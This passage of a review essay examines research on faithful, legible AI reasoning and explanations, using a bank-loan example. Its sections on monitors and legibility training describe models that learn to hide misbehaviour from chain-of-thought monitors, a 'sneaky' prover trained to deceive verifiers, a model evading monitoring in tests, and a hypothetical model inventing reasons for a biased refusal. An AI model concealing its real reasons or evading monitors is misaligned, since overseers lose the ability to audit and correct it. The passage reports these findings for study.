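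The researchers also tried a language model as the rater. Of the direct summaries that both assessed, the model approved 83% overall and the people approved 22%. The model did far better when it was given the pipeline's report to compare against, flagging 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the log.

### Faithful to the log or to the model

A perfect score in this experiment would mean that the explanation matches the log, but the log doesn't contain the computation that chose each action. Vineis and colleagues state that their method can explain only behaviour and evidence that the trace records.

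Their schema treats the agent's written reflections as one of two kinds of evidence. An agent that writes "the applicant's income is too low" and then refuses the loan could receive the label "self grounded", meaning it acted on evidence from its own text. But the hint experiments show that such text may omit the deciding factor, in which case the report would omit it too.

Suppose the log shows that the bank's agent looked up the applicant's neighbourhood, then her income, and then refused her. An explanation faithful to the log would list both searches, and she would learn more from it than from a letter about income. She could object that the bank should not have looked up her neighbourhood, and a reviewer could uphold that objection without knowing what happened inside the network. But if she claims that she was refused because of her neighbourhood, the log isn't enough to settle the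 matter. The bank would have to rerun the agent with a different neighbourhood in the search result and everything else unchanged, and do so several times, since the agent may not always make the same decision.

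## Training experiments: teaching free-form models to reason in ways others can follow

Rerunning the bank's agent might reveal what influenced its decision, but improving its next explanation requires changing the model. Several groups have tried to do this while still letting the model write freely. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers a question several times, software gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Developers often reward only a correct final answer, which gives the model no incentive to reason readably, let alone faithfully.

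### A small model as the reader

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid, did so reliably with solutions from before the training, but more slowly and less accurately with later ones.

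The team's remedy was a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier*, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles. When told to be helpful, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and when told to be sneaky, it should write wrong ones that do. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then train the prover against it. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch of attempts, the reward is

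$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sneaky role exposes tricks that fool the verifier, so the next verifier can learn to resist them.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions more quickly and reliably, although the training had used no human judgments of readability. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

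The method needs problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The sneaky solutions also became harder for contractors to catch, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, so training also made that network better at deceiving people.

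Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as the ability to check a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and they don't claim that their solutions are faithful. Legibility may be enough for the loan. A letter saying that three times 12,000 is 36,000, which is more than the applicant earns, gives a good reason for the refusal however the model reached it. Legibility wouldn't be enough if the bank relied on the model's judgment of a business plan, because the applicant would have no rule to check the reasons against.

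### Reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried to improve faithfulness itself. They suspected that reasoning others can follow to the same conclusion is more likely to be the model's real reasoning. Their method, REMUL, has a "speaker" model write a chain of thought and an answer. Software cuts the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and passes each beginning, without the speaker's answer, to three "listener" models, which continue it to an answer of their own. The speaker earns a point for every match:

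$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[\,a_j^i = a\,]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_j^i$ is the answer that listener $i$ reaches from beginning $j$. The speaker can earn the maximum of nine points even if its answer is wrong.

With this reward alone, the open model Qwen3-14B lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. When the researchers expanded the reward to include a bonus for correct answers, the two goals interfered with each other and the model often got worse at both. They therefore addressed accuracy in a separate stage, training a small set of additional weights on the final answer but not on the chain of thought.

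The speaker trained on 1,250 questions from five reasoning tasks. The tests used four other benchmarks: BBEH, a mixed set of hard questions; ZebraLogicBench, which has logic puzzles; MuSR, which has murder mysteries; and FOLIO, which has problems in formal logic. For Qwen3-14B, the scores before and after REMUL were:

| Measure | BBEH | ZebraLogicBench | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31.3% → 33.3% | 32.6% → 35.7% | 65.8% → 65.8% | 75.3% → 77.3% |
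| Acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | 56.7% → 59.3% | 67.3% → 70.1% | 76.4% → 79.5% | 63.0% → 64.6% |
| Dependence on the chain, tested by cutting it short | 0.580 → 0.626 | 0.520 → 0.566 | 0.332 → 0.325 | 0.284 → 0.332 |
| Dependence on the chain, tested by planting mistakes | 0.621 → 0.661 | 0.793 → 0.826 | 0.708 → 0.722 | 0.667 → 0.703 |

A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, acknowledged hints 2.5 points more often on average, the same gain as Qwen3-14B, and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

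Nearly every figure improved slightly. BBEH has 120 questions, so the gain in accuracy there is two or three more correct answers. On the same benchmark, the trained model still failed to credit the hint in about 41% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Accuracy never fell, so more wrong answers can't explain REMUL's gains on the two measures of dependence. Those measures count correct answers, and a model that was wrong more often could score higher on them.

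On every benchmark, all three faithfulness scores were lower after the separate correction than after the listener training alone. This is plausible, since the correction changes the model's answers without training it to change its reasons.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model directly to mention hints. On BBEH it acknowledged them 71.2% of the time, far more often than the model trained with REMUL. But on all four benchmarks it depended less on its chain of thought than the untrained model did. The training improved its results on one test of faithfulness and worsened them on the others, so a good score on a test used as the training target is weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

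REMUL also made the model write fewer phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", which usually mark a change of direction. This makes the chain easier to follow, but if the model did change direction before reaching its answer, a chain that omits the change is a less accurate record.

### A fixed order of sections

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, taught models to write freely within six sections: a restatement of the problem, a list of facts, a plan, the reasoning, the answer, and a self-assessment with a confidence score from 0 to 10. They had Qwen3-8B write responses in this form to 10,000 mathematics problems, one section at a time. They then trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the roughly 8,000 responses with correct answers. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 mostly harder problems followed, with a reward made up of four equal parts:

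$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{order}} + r_{\text{references}} + r_{\text{confidence}}\right)$$

The first part rewards a correct answer, and the second rewards having all the sections in the right order. The third gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the reasoning. The fourth is $1 - (p - c)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence divided by 10 and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of problem earns the most, on average, by stating a confidence of 7, so this part rewards honest confidence scores.

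The third part is crude because it rewards a word that refers to a section, whether or not the reasoning uses that section. On AIME-2024, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the share of the 8B model's reasoning sections that cited the list of facts from 32% to 87%. A judging model found that 99% of the reasoning sections kept to the listed facts before this stage and 100% did afterwards. The reward thus produced many more citations, but adherence to the facts had almost no room to improve. Sun and colleagues report that corrupting the first three sections sharply reduced accuracy, which is better evidence that the models use these sections.

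They also gave the models a hint that a professor had indicated the correct answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed a wrong answer to a right one. The 8B model acknowledged the hint in 95.7% of such cases on AIME-2024, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the figures were 85.6% and 81.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. The researchers partly credit the list of facts, because a model that has to list everything it was given will probably list the hint. Such a list would also include a loan officer's note in an application, but not a prejudice acquired in training, because that isn't among the facts the model was given.

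Accuracy was broadly similar to that of the ordinary models, with the largest difference on AIME-2024. The clearest improvement was in how closely the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. On another set of 500 mathematics problems, the two differed by 3.2 points on average for the 8B model, compared with 10.5 for the ordinary model. A bank could use this kind of confidence score to decide which applications need a human reviewer, even if the reasons given with it are incomplete.

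### Training the explanation directly

Nobody has a collection of known true explanations to train a model on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built a substitute from the model's own behaviour. They hid each word of a sentence in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

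$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word $w$ hidden. In "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the word with the largest drop would be "hate". The researchers trained models to name this word, to hide it, or to replace it with one that should reverse the classification. An explanation passed their test if making the corresponding edit did change the answer.

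The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style of explanation. For a model with 13 billion parameters classifying the sentiment of short texts, the rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the explanation named the word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it rewrote the sentence. Training in one style also helped with the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. But Doi and colleagues found that the gain carried over to new tasks in only one style. In the samples they checked, even the explanations they had built for training passed only 30% to 44% of the time, probably because an answer often depends on more than one word.

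Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for disclosing what influenced its answers instead of supplying the explanations. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, with "to be helpful" and "to take credit" as the options. The researchers inserted the word "secretly" and checked whether the answer changed. The model earned a reward if it mentioned "secretly" when the word had changed the answer, or left it out when the word hadn't. The final score was the correlation between influence and mention across many examples, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted word would score zero.

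This training raised the correlation for inserted words to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. Both learned to do this fairly well (0.537 and 0.552), but they still didn't name the word when asked to explain their answers. A model can therefore have usable information about what influenced its answer and still leave it out of its explanation.

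Disclosure carried over to datasets not used in training, with correlations of up to 0.691. The paper gives this figure, and two others for a different kind of cue, under both training methods, so some of them may be copying errors. Disclosure hardly carried over to other kinds of influence. When the researchers trained Llama on inserted words and tested it on a user's suggested answer, the correlation was 0.178. Qwen showed no comparable effect, and neither model did when trained on suggested answers and tested on inserted words.

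This is a serious limitation for a bank. It could train a model to disclose when a loan officer's opinion affected a decision, but it couldn't assume the model would also disclose the effect of an applicant's neighbourhood. Cheah and colleagues also warn that they recorded which words were influential before training, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the models' answers rather than in their explanations.

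### When other models follow the wrong reasons

REMUL relies on the idea that good reasoning leads other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested how often a model's reasoning does this. They took the chain of thought from one model, had another program remove any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models in place of their own reasoning. They also tried reasoning assembled sentence by sentence from several models. On 100 problems that required calculating a medical value from a patient's notes, shared reasoning raised agreement between five models from 25% to 66%. On a test of general reasoning, the assembled version raised agreement from 54% to 62%.

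The models also converged on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B answered 43% of the medical problems correctly with its own reasoning, but only 24% when given a much smaller model's reasoning. Pal and colleagues then trained another small model on the same problems, rewarding correct answers. The agreement its reasoning produced in other models rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed at about 0.30.

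A small group of researchers who rated some of these explanations also preferred the ones that made models agree, and agreement predicted their ratings better than accuracy did. If both models and people follow confident mistakes, rewarding a model for reasoning that others follow can encourage it to make them. REMUL's separate training on correct answers provides some protection, but it doesn't require the stated reasons to be the ones the model actually used.

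### Penalising what a model writes

These experiments reward a model for putting more information into its reasoning. A developer might instead have a second program, called a monitor, read the chain of thought and penalise signs of misconduct. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that including such a monitor in the reward can teach a model to keep misbehaving without revealing it in its chain of thought.

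In the loan example, suppose that using the applicant's neighbourhood improves a model's predictions, and that the developer penalises any chain that mentions it. The model can then get the highest reward by using the neighbourhood and leaving it out of the chain. If it does, the penalty has removed the evidence an auditor would need.

Chains of thought can become less informative even without penalties. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes experiments in programming, mathematics and formal proof, in which small models could earn rewards by cheating. In two of the three, chains became less informative when models were rewarded only for the task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor slowed the cheating but made the chains less informative in all three. A reward for chains that reveal more about the output kept the monitor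 accurate and prevented the cheating. Like REMUL's reward, it favours reasoning that lets someone else predict what the model will do.

### What OpenAI reports about its own models

Companies that build the largest models have a practical interest in this, because they use chains of thought to look for misconduct. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In December 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In March 2026, it published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

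Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored chains of thought in some of its training. In some runs for recent models, the language models that scored transcripts for the reward could read the reasoning, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. The word "accidentally" implies that OpenAI intends to keep chains of thought out of the scoring, but also that the intention alone isn't a reliable safeguard.

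In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack, the system card, the technical report published with the model, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring in tests where OpenAI instructed it to do so.

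OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, that it found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. It still describes monitorability as a core goal, but says developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

Comparing two models can't show what caused the decrease. Astra's architecture is one possible factor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation that never appears as text. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability. OpenAI had already released many of its tests and added results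 for older models, up to GPT-5.4, to those models' system cards, which at least makes the trend easier for others to follow.

### Whether reasoning that others can follow is faithful

A model can earn REMUL's reward honestly or dishonestly. Suppose the bank's model, which refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, assesses an applicant from there who earns four times her instalments. If its chain discusses only her income, listeners that don't refuse people for their neighbourhood will probably approve her, and the model will lose points. It could regain them by naming the neighbourhood as its reason, or by inventing a weakness in her application that persuades the listeners to refuse her. The transfer experiments suggest that inventing a weakness could work.

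To find out which of these a model learns, researchers could train one to refuse applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and confirm the effect by changing only the neighbourhood. They would then train it with REMUL's reward, without rewarding any mention of the neighbourhood, and compare how often the neighbourhood appears in the chain before and after. They would also have to repeat the neighbourhood swap at the end, because the training might have made the model rely less on the neighbourhood. If the listeners agreed more often and the neighbourhood appeared in the chain more often, the training would have made the model more faithful. If only the agreement rose, the model would have learned to argue better for a decision it had made on other grounds.

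The closest existing evidence is REMUL's hint test, since its training wasn't designed to reward mentioning hints. Acknowledgement of hints rose by only 2.5 points on average. Acknowledging a hint is also easier than acknowledging a habit acquired in training, because the model can quote the hint from the prompt.

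## Studies with people: who understands and checks better

REMUL trained its model with other models as listeners. People, including the loan officers and applicants who receive a bank's explanations, may react quite differently to the same reasoning.

Suppose a clerk has typed 12,000 instead of 1,200 for an applicant's yearly instalments, the system has refused her, and a loan officer reads the explanation before the letter goes out. A researcher studying the officer could measure four outcomes:

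- *Liking:* he finds the explanation clear and satisfying.
- *Trust:* he has more confidence in the system after reading it.
- *Understanding:* he can predict what the system would do if her income were 36,000.
- *Catching errors:* he notices that 12,000 isn't the figure on her application form.

Only the last would help this applicant, because the officer could like the explanation, trust the system and predict its decisions perfectly, and still send the letter.

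### Auditors and an expert system

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three kinds of explanation, called trace, justification and strategy. For MYCIN's tetracycline rule, a trace would show that the program applied the rule because the patient was seven. A justification would add that the drug blackens developing teeth, and a strategy would describe the program's general plan for choosing a treatment.

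The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This fits Clancey's experience with MYCIN, whose rules left out the reasons behind them. It also suggests that working professionals, not only students, want those reasons.

But the experiment measured changes in the auditors' beliefs, so a convincing justification for bad advice could have produced the same result. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields it is especially hard to tell whether greater acceptance of advice is an improvement.

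Later work on shopping advice also treated trust as the goal. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, proposed using explanations to overcome obstacles to consumers' trust in online advisers. A bank has a more specific goal. It needs its loan officers to accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. To measure this, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong.

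### Judging answers that people can't work out themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such an experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

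The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer. A second also saw the model's full chain of thought, which the paper calls a "reasoning trace", though it is only stated reasoning. A third saw a summary of the chain in under 250 words. The other two saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, with arguments only for the answer in one group and arguments on both sides in the other.

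| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

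In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers with a chain of thought than with no explanation, and they accepted wrong answers equally often. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

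The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well people told the answers apart. Someone who accepts everything or decides by coin toss scores about zero. By this measure, the chain of thought did as well as the two-sided explanation.

The paper's own measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%), against 41.9% for the chain and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they recruited every group from the same population.

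The results don't establish that chains of thought help, either. Each difference in the table has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, before allowing for each person having judged several answers. The researchers compared every condition with the two-sided explanation, and two of the results for judgments reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. People were more likely to accept a wrong answer with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017), and they judged fewer answers correctly with no explanation (p = 0.032). Neither result would pass a strict correction for the twelve comparisons, which would require a p-value below about 0.004. The advantage of two-sided over one-sided explanations is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating.

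Which explanation works best also depends on how often the AI is right. If $a$ is the share of its answers that are right, $H$ the share of right answers that people accept, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{share judged correctly} = aH + (1-a)(1-F)$$

When half the AI's answers are wrong, as in the experiment, people judge about 60% of them correctly with either the chain or the two-sided explanation. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge 73.6% correctly with the chain and 67.0% with the two-sided explanation, because people who read both sides reject more of the right answers. Accepting every answer unread would give 95%. People would probably trust a more reliable system more, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how well people must tell right answers from wrong ones before reading explanations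 improves on accepting everything a good system produces.

The paper gives an example of a two-sided explanation for an integral that the AI had solved correctly. Its arguments against the answer are that someone might mishandle a substitution or forget a factor of one half, but the solution contains neither mistake. A reader who can't do the calculus learns that an error is possible but not whether there is one. Such warnings could make people more suspicious of everything. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, in which interventions reduced over-reliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance.

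### Helpful explanations and correct judgments

The last column of the table records whether participants thought the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation most helpful, although another model had written it afterwards from only the problem and the answer. They rated the chain of thought least helpful, even though it was the only text DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working out its answer. Similarly, in a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues that the paper cites, people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

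When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. But the researchers asked about helpfulness after each participant had judged the answer, and someone who had just decided that the answer was wrong had an obvious reason to call the reasoning unhelpful. The figures therefore don't establish that the chains that seem most helpful are the most misleading.

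### Which sentence led to which

Participants in that study reported whether they understood the AI's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people understand such reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B write chains of thought for 15 school mathematics problems. For each sentence in a chain, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate that sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result.

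Eighty native English speakers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked one sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which affected it, and showed how the later sentence changed when that one was deleted. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, the majority was right only about 40% of the time.

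In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," without which the model would have started to plan its calculation instead. An earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is the more natural choice.

This mistake is less alarming than the headline result suggests. Deleting the restatement made no difference because the model could still get the 60 metres from the problem itself. The method counts a sentence only if removing it alone changes the outcome, so it misses facts that appear twice. Participants who chose the restatement correctly identified where the number came from, but were wrong about what prompted the model to mention it at that point.

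A reader can check the answer by multiplying 3 by 3 by 60 without knowing which sentence led to which. Similarly, a loan officer can check a ratio by dividing 30,000 by 12,000, whatever caused the model to write it down. But to learn why the model had started discussing the applicant's neighbourhood, he would need the kind of understanding that Levy and colleagues tested, and their results suggest that reading the chain wouldn't give it to him. The experiment provides no evidence about catching errors, since the models had solved every problem correctly.

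### Sources and contradictions

A reader who can't judge a model's reasoning may still be able to check its sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how people use a language model's answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

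Their first finding agrees with earlier work on conventional classifiers by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. In the exam experiment, the one-sided explanation came closest to this pattern, raising acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, though the second increase is well within the margin of error.

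Their finding on sources is encouraging for traceable systems, because a source is one kind of recorded step. If an explanation links the 12,000 to a scan of the application form, the loan officer can quickly find the clerk's mistake, but only if the link leads to the right document. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues expect that junk sources or broken links wouldn't help.

Contradictions inside an explanation also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Such contradictions arise partly because developers don't train language models to write only logically consistent text. If the bank's letter calls the applicant's income ample in one paragraph and too low in the next, the officer has a reason to check the file. Software that polished the letter could remove the contradiction without changing the decision, which would make the error harder to catch.

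Reinhard, Li and colleagues, in *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, built sources into a prototype for customer support at a mobile phone company. The prototype also showed colour-coded phrases, similar cases, suggested questions, missing information that would change the answer, a confidence score, and a chain of thought. Eight experienced users of generative AI each tried it for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud.

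The participants asked for sources they could click on and complained about the amount of text. Some wanted explanations of the explanations. In their view, the chain of thought inspired trust but was too vague to act on. Two of them treated disagreement between alternative answers as a sign that the original might be wrong, and agreement as a sign that it was right. Agreement is the weaker sign, because the transfer experiments by Pal and colleagues showed that models can converge on the same wrong answer.

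The confidence score was nearly always high, and one participant worried that it would encourage blind trust. The prototype based the score on how similar texts were in its search system. A help article can closely match a question about roaming charges and still be out of date, so a high score could accompany a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose study Palod and colleagues cite, found that even good confidence scores didn't improve people's decisions, though they brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy.

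Reinhard and colleagues designed the prototype to encourage appropriate reliance but didn't measure reliance, and their participants weren't support agents. The study is useful for finding out what annoys people about explanations, and too much text was one of the main complaints.

### Sentences against highlighted words

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why an AI system had judged a product review to be genuine or fake, but asked participants only for their opinions.

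For one of these studies, the researchers interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake. They put the answers, such as contradictions, vague praise and odd grammar, into a prompt for ChatGPT. The model classified each review and explained its verdict by naming a cue, how a person would perceive it, and why it mattered. A further step rewrote this explanation for shoppers using only the previous step's output. The design is partly bounded because it steers the model towards concepts chosen beforehand. The alternative explanation coloured the words in the review that had most influenced a separate classifier.

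One review described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction, along with repeated phrases such as "Highly recommend". The highlighted version showed the review with some words in colour.

The researchers showed 166 online shoppers both highlighting and written explanations for six reviews. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust, and 1.20 for help with the decision. These are large preferences for the written explanations. In their comments, many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, although a few liked its speed. Some found the written explanations too long, and several suggested combining the two.

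The questionnaire was supposed to measure separate qualities, but the ratings were almost perfectly correlated, at about 0.99 for satisfaction and ease of understanding and about 0.97 for trust and ease of understanding. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer. So when people report that they understand an explanation, they may mean little more than that they like it. A researcher who wants to measure understanding has to set a task, such as predicting the next decision.

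The study couldn't measure whether people caught errors, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly. The researchers also didn't try to make the written explanations match the model's internal logic. They argue that an explanation should be accountable to both the system's decision and the evidence in the world, and they recommend testing each. Citing the contradiction about the two children meets the second requirement well, because a shopper can reread the review and find both presents. It would be useful to know how many shoppers would do so, and how many would notice if the model had invented the contradiction.

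### Whether traces help people check

An experiment would need to give one group a structured trace and another group fluent prose with the same content to isolate the effect of the trace. None of the studies above does this. The written explanations of fake reviews and the highlighting came from different models and contained different information. A justification includes facts that a rule trace leaves out. The clinician in VERDICT preferred its explanations, but was comparing systems that had sometimes reached different decisions. People also rated the checked narratives about AI agents as more complete than the unchecked ones, but the content of those narratives differed too.

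A bank could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would randomly give its loan officers either numbered steps or a letter containing the same figures, rules and links in the same order. Half the files would contain a planted fault, such as a mistyped figure, a missing condition or a misapplied rule. The bank would count the faults officers caught and the correct decisions they questioned, and record how long they took. It would then ask them to predict a few further decisions and, after that, to say which format they liked.

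The experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. If officers catch about half the faults, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take roughly 400 judgments of faulty files in each format, and more if the same officer judges many of them. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

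Their comparison of the full chain with its summary comes closest to testing the effect of length. With the full chain, people accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, and told them apart a little better. This doesn't suggest that length cancels the benefit, but the difference is too small to rely on. The summary for the integral gave the result after the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations", leaving out the part that a reader could have checked.

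Reasoning that looks rigorous could still make people check it less carefully, as VERDICT's developers warned. None of the experiments above tested this. A study could give two groups the same faulty steps, one group in plain language and the other in logical notation, and count how often each group finds the fault. OpenAI's contractors judged mathematics solutions more quickly and reliably after the model was trained for legibility, which suggests that plainer steps are easier to check, although the training changed the solutions as well as their style.

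The evidence on experts and lay users is even more limited. In the exam experiment, participants said beforehand whether they knew how to solve each problem. When they thought they knew the answer, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with the chain of thought. When they thought they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. This suggests that a chain helps people who know least and distracts people who know more. The paper claims the opposite, that chains and summaries seem to help most when people are familiar with the problem. But some of these groups could contain as few as 11 judgments, and none of the participants was an expert.

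Levy and colleagues found no difference by education or experience with AI, but all their participants had degrees. Ye and Johnson studied only professionals. None of these researchers gave the same faulty explanations to experts and lay users and compared what each group caught.

Expertise in the subject may matter less than having something to compare the explanation with. The applicant probably knows less about lending than the loan officer, but she knows that she would pay 1,200 a year. If the explanation gives 12,000 instead, she is likely to spot the mistake before he does.

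## Records from systems in use

Every participant in an experiment sees the explanation, but people affected by a system in everyday use might not. An applicant can get a mistyped figure corrected only if the bank shows it to her and someone there has to act on her objection. Audits, public inquiries and incident reports are the main evidence on whether people see such errors and get them corrected.

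### Sources attached to fluent answers

By 2023, legal research companies were promoting language models that cite sources in their answers. These products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt, so the answer can link to real cases. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, meaning the model wouldn't make any up.

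*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford University study, reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools. The products of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The final version of the study appeared in 2025, but its data are older and provide little evidence about today's tools. Outsiders could not easily assess the vendors' promises because the vendors kept their systems closed.

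Newer research assistants seldom invent sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, and its audit of 4,863 citations found about 35 invented sources (0.7%). GLM-5.1 did worst, with 84.7% of its sources real, and most of the sources it invented were clinical trial registration numbers. But of 4,649 citations to real sources, 15.9% (about 740) did not support the claim they were cited for, which is roughly 20 for every invented source. The 15.9% comes from the audit's primary judge, and a stricter or more lenient judge would have produced a different figure.

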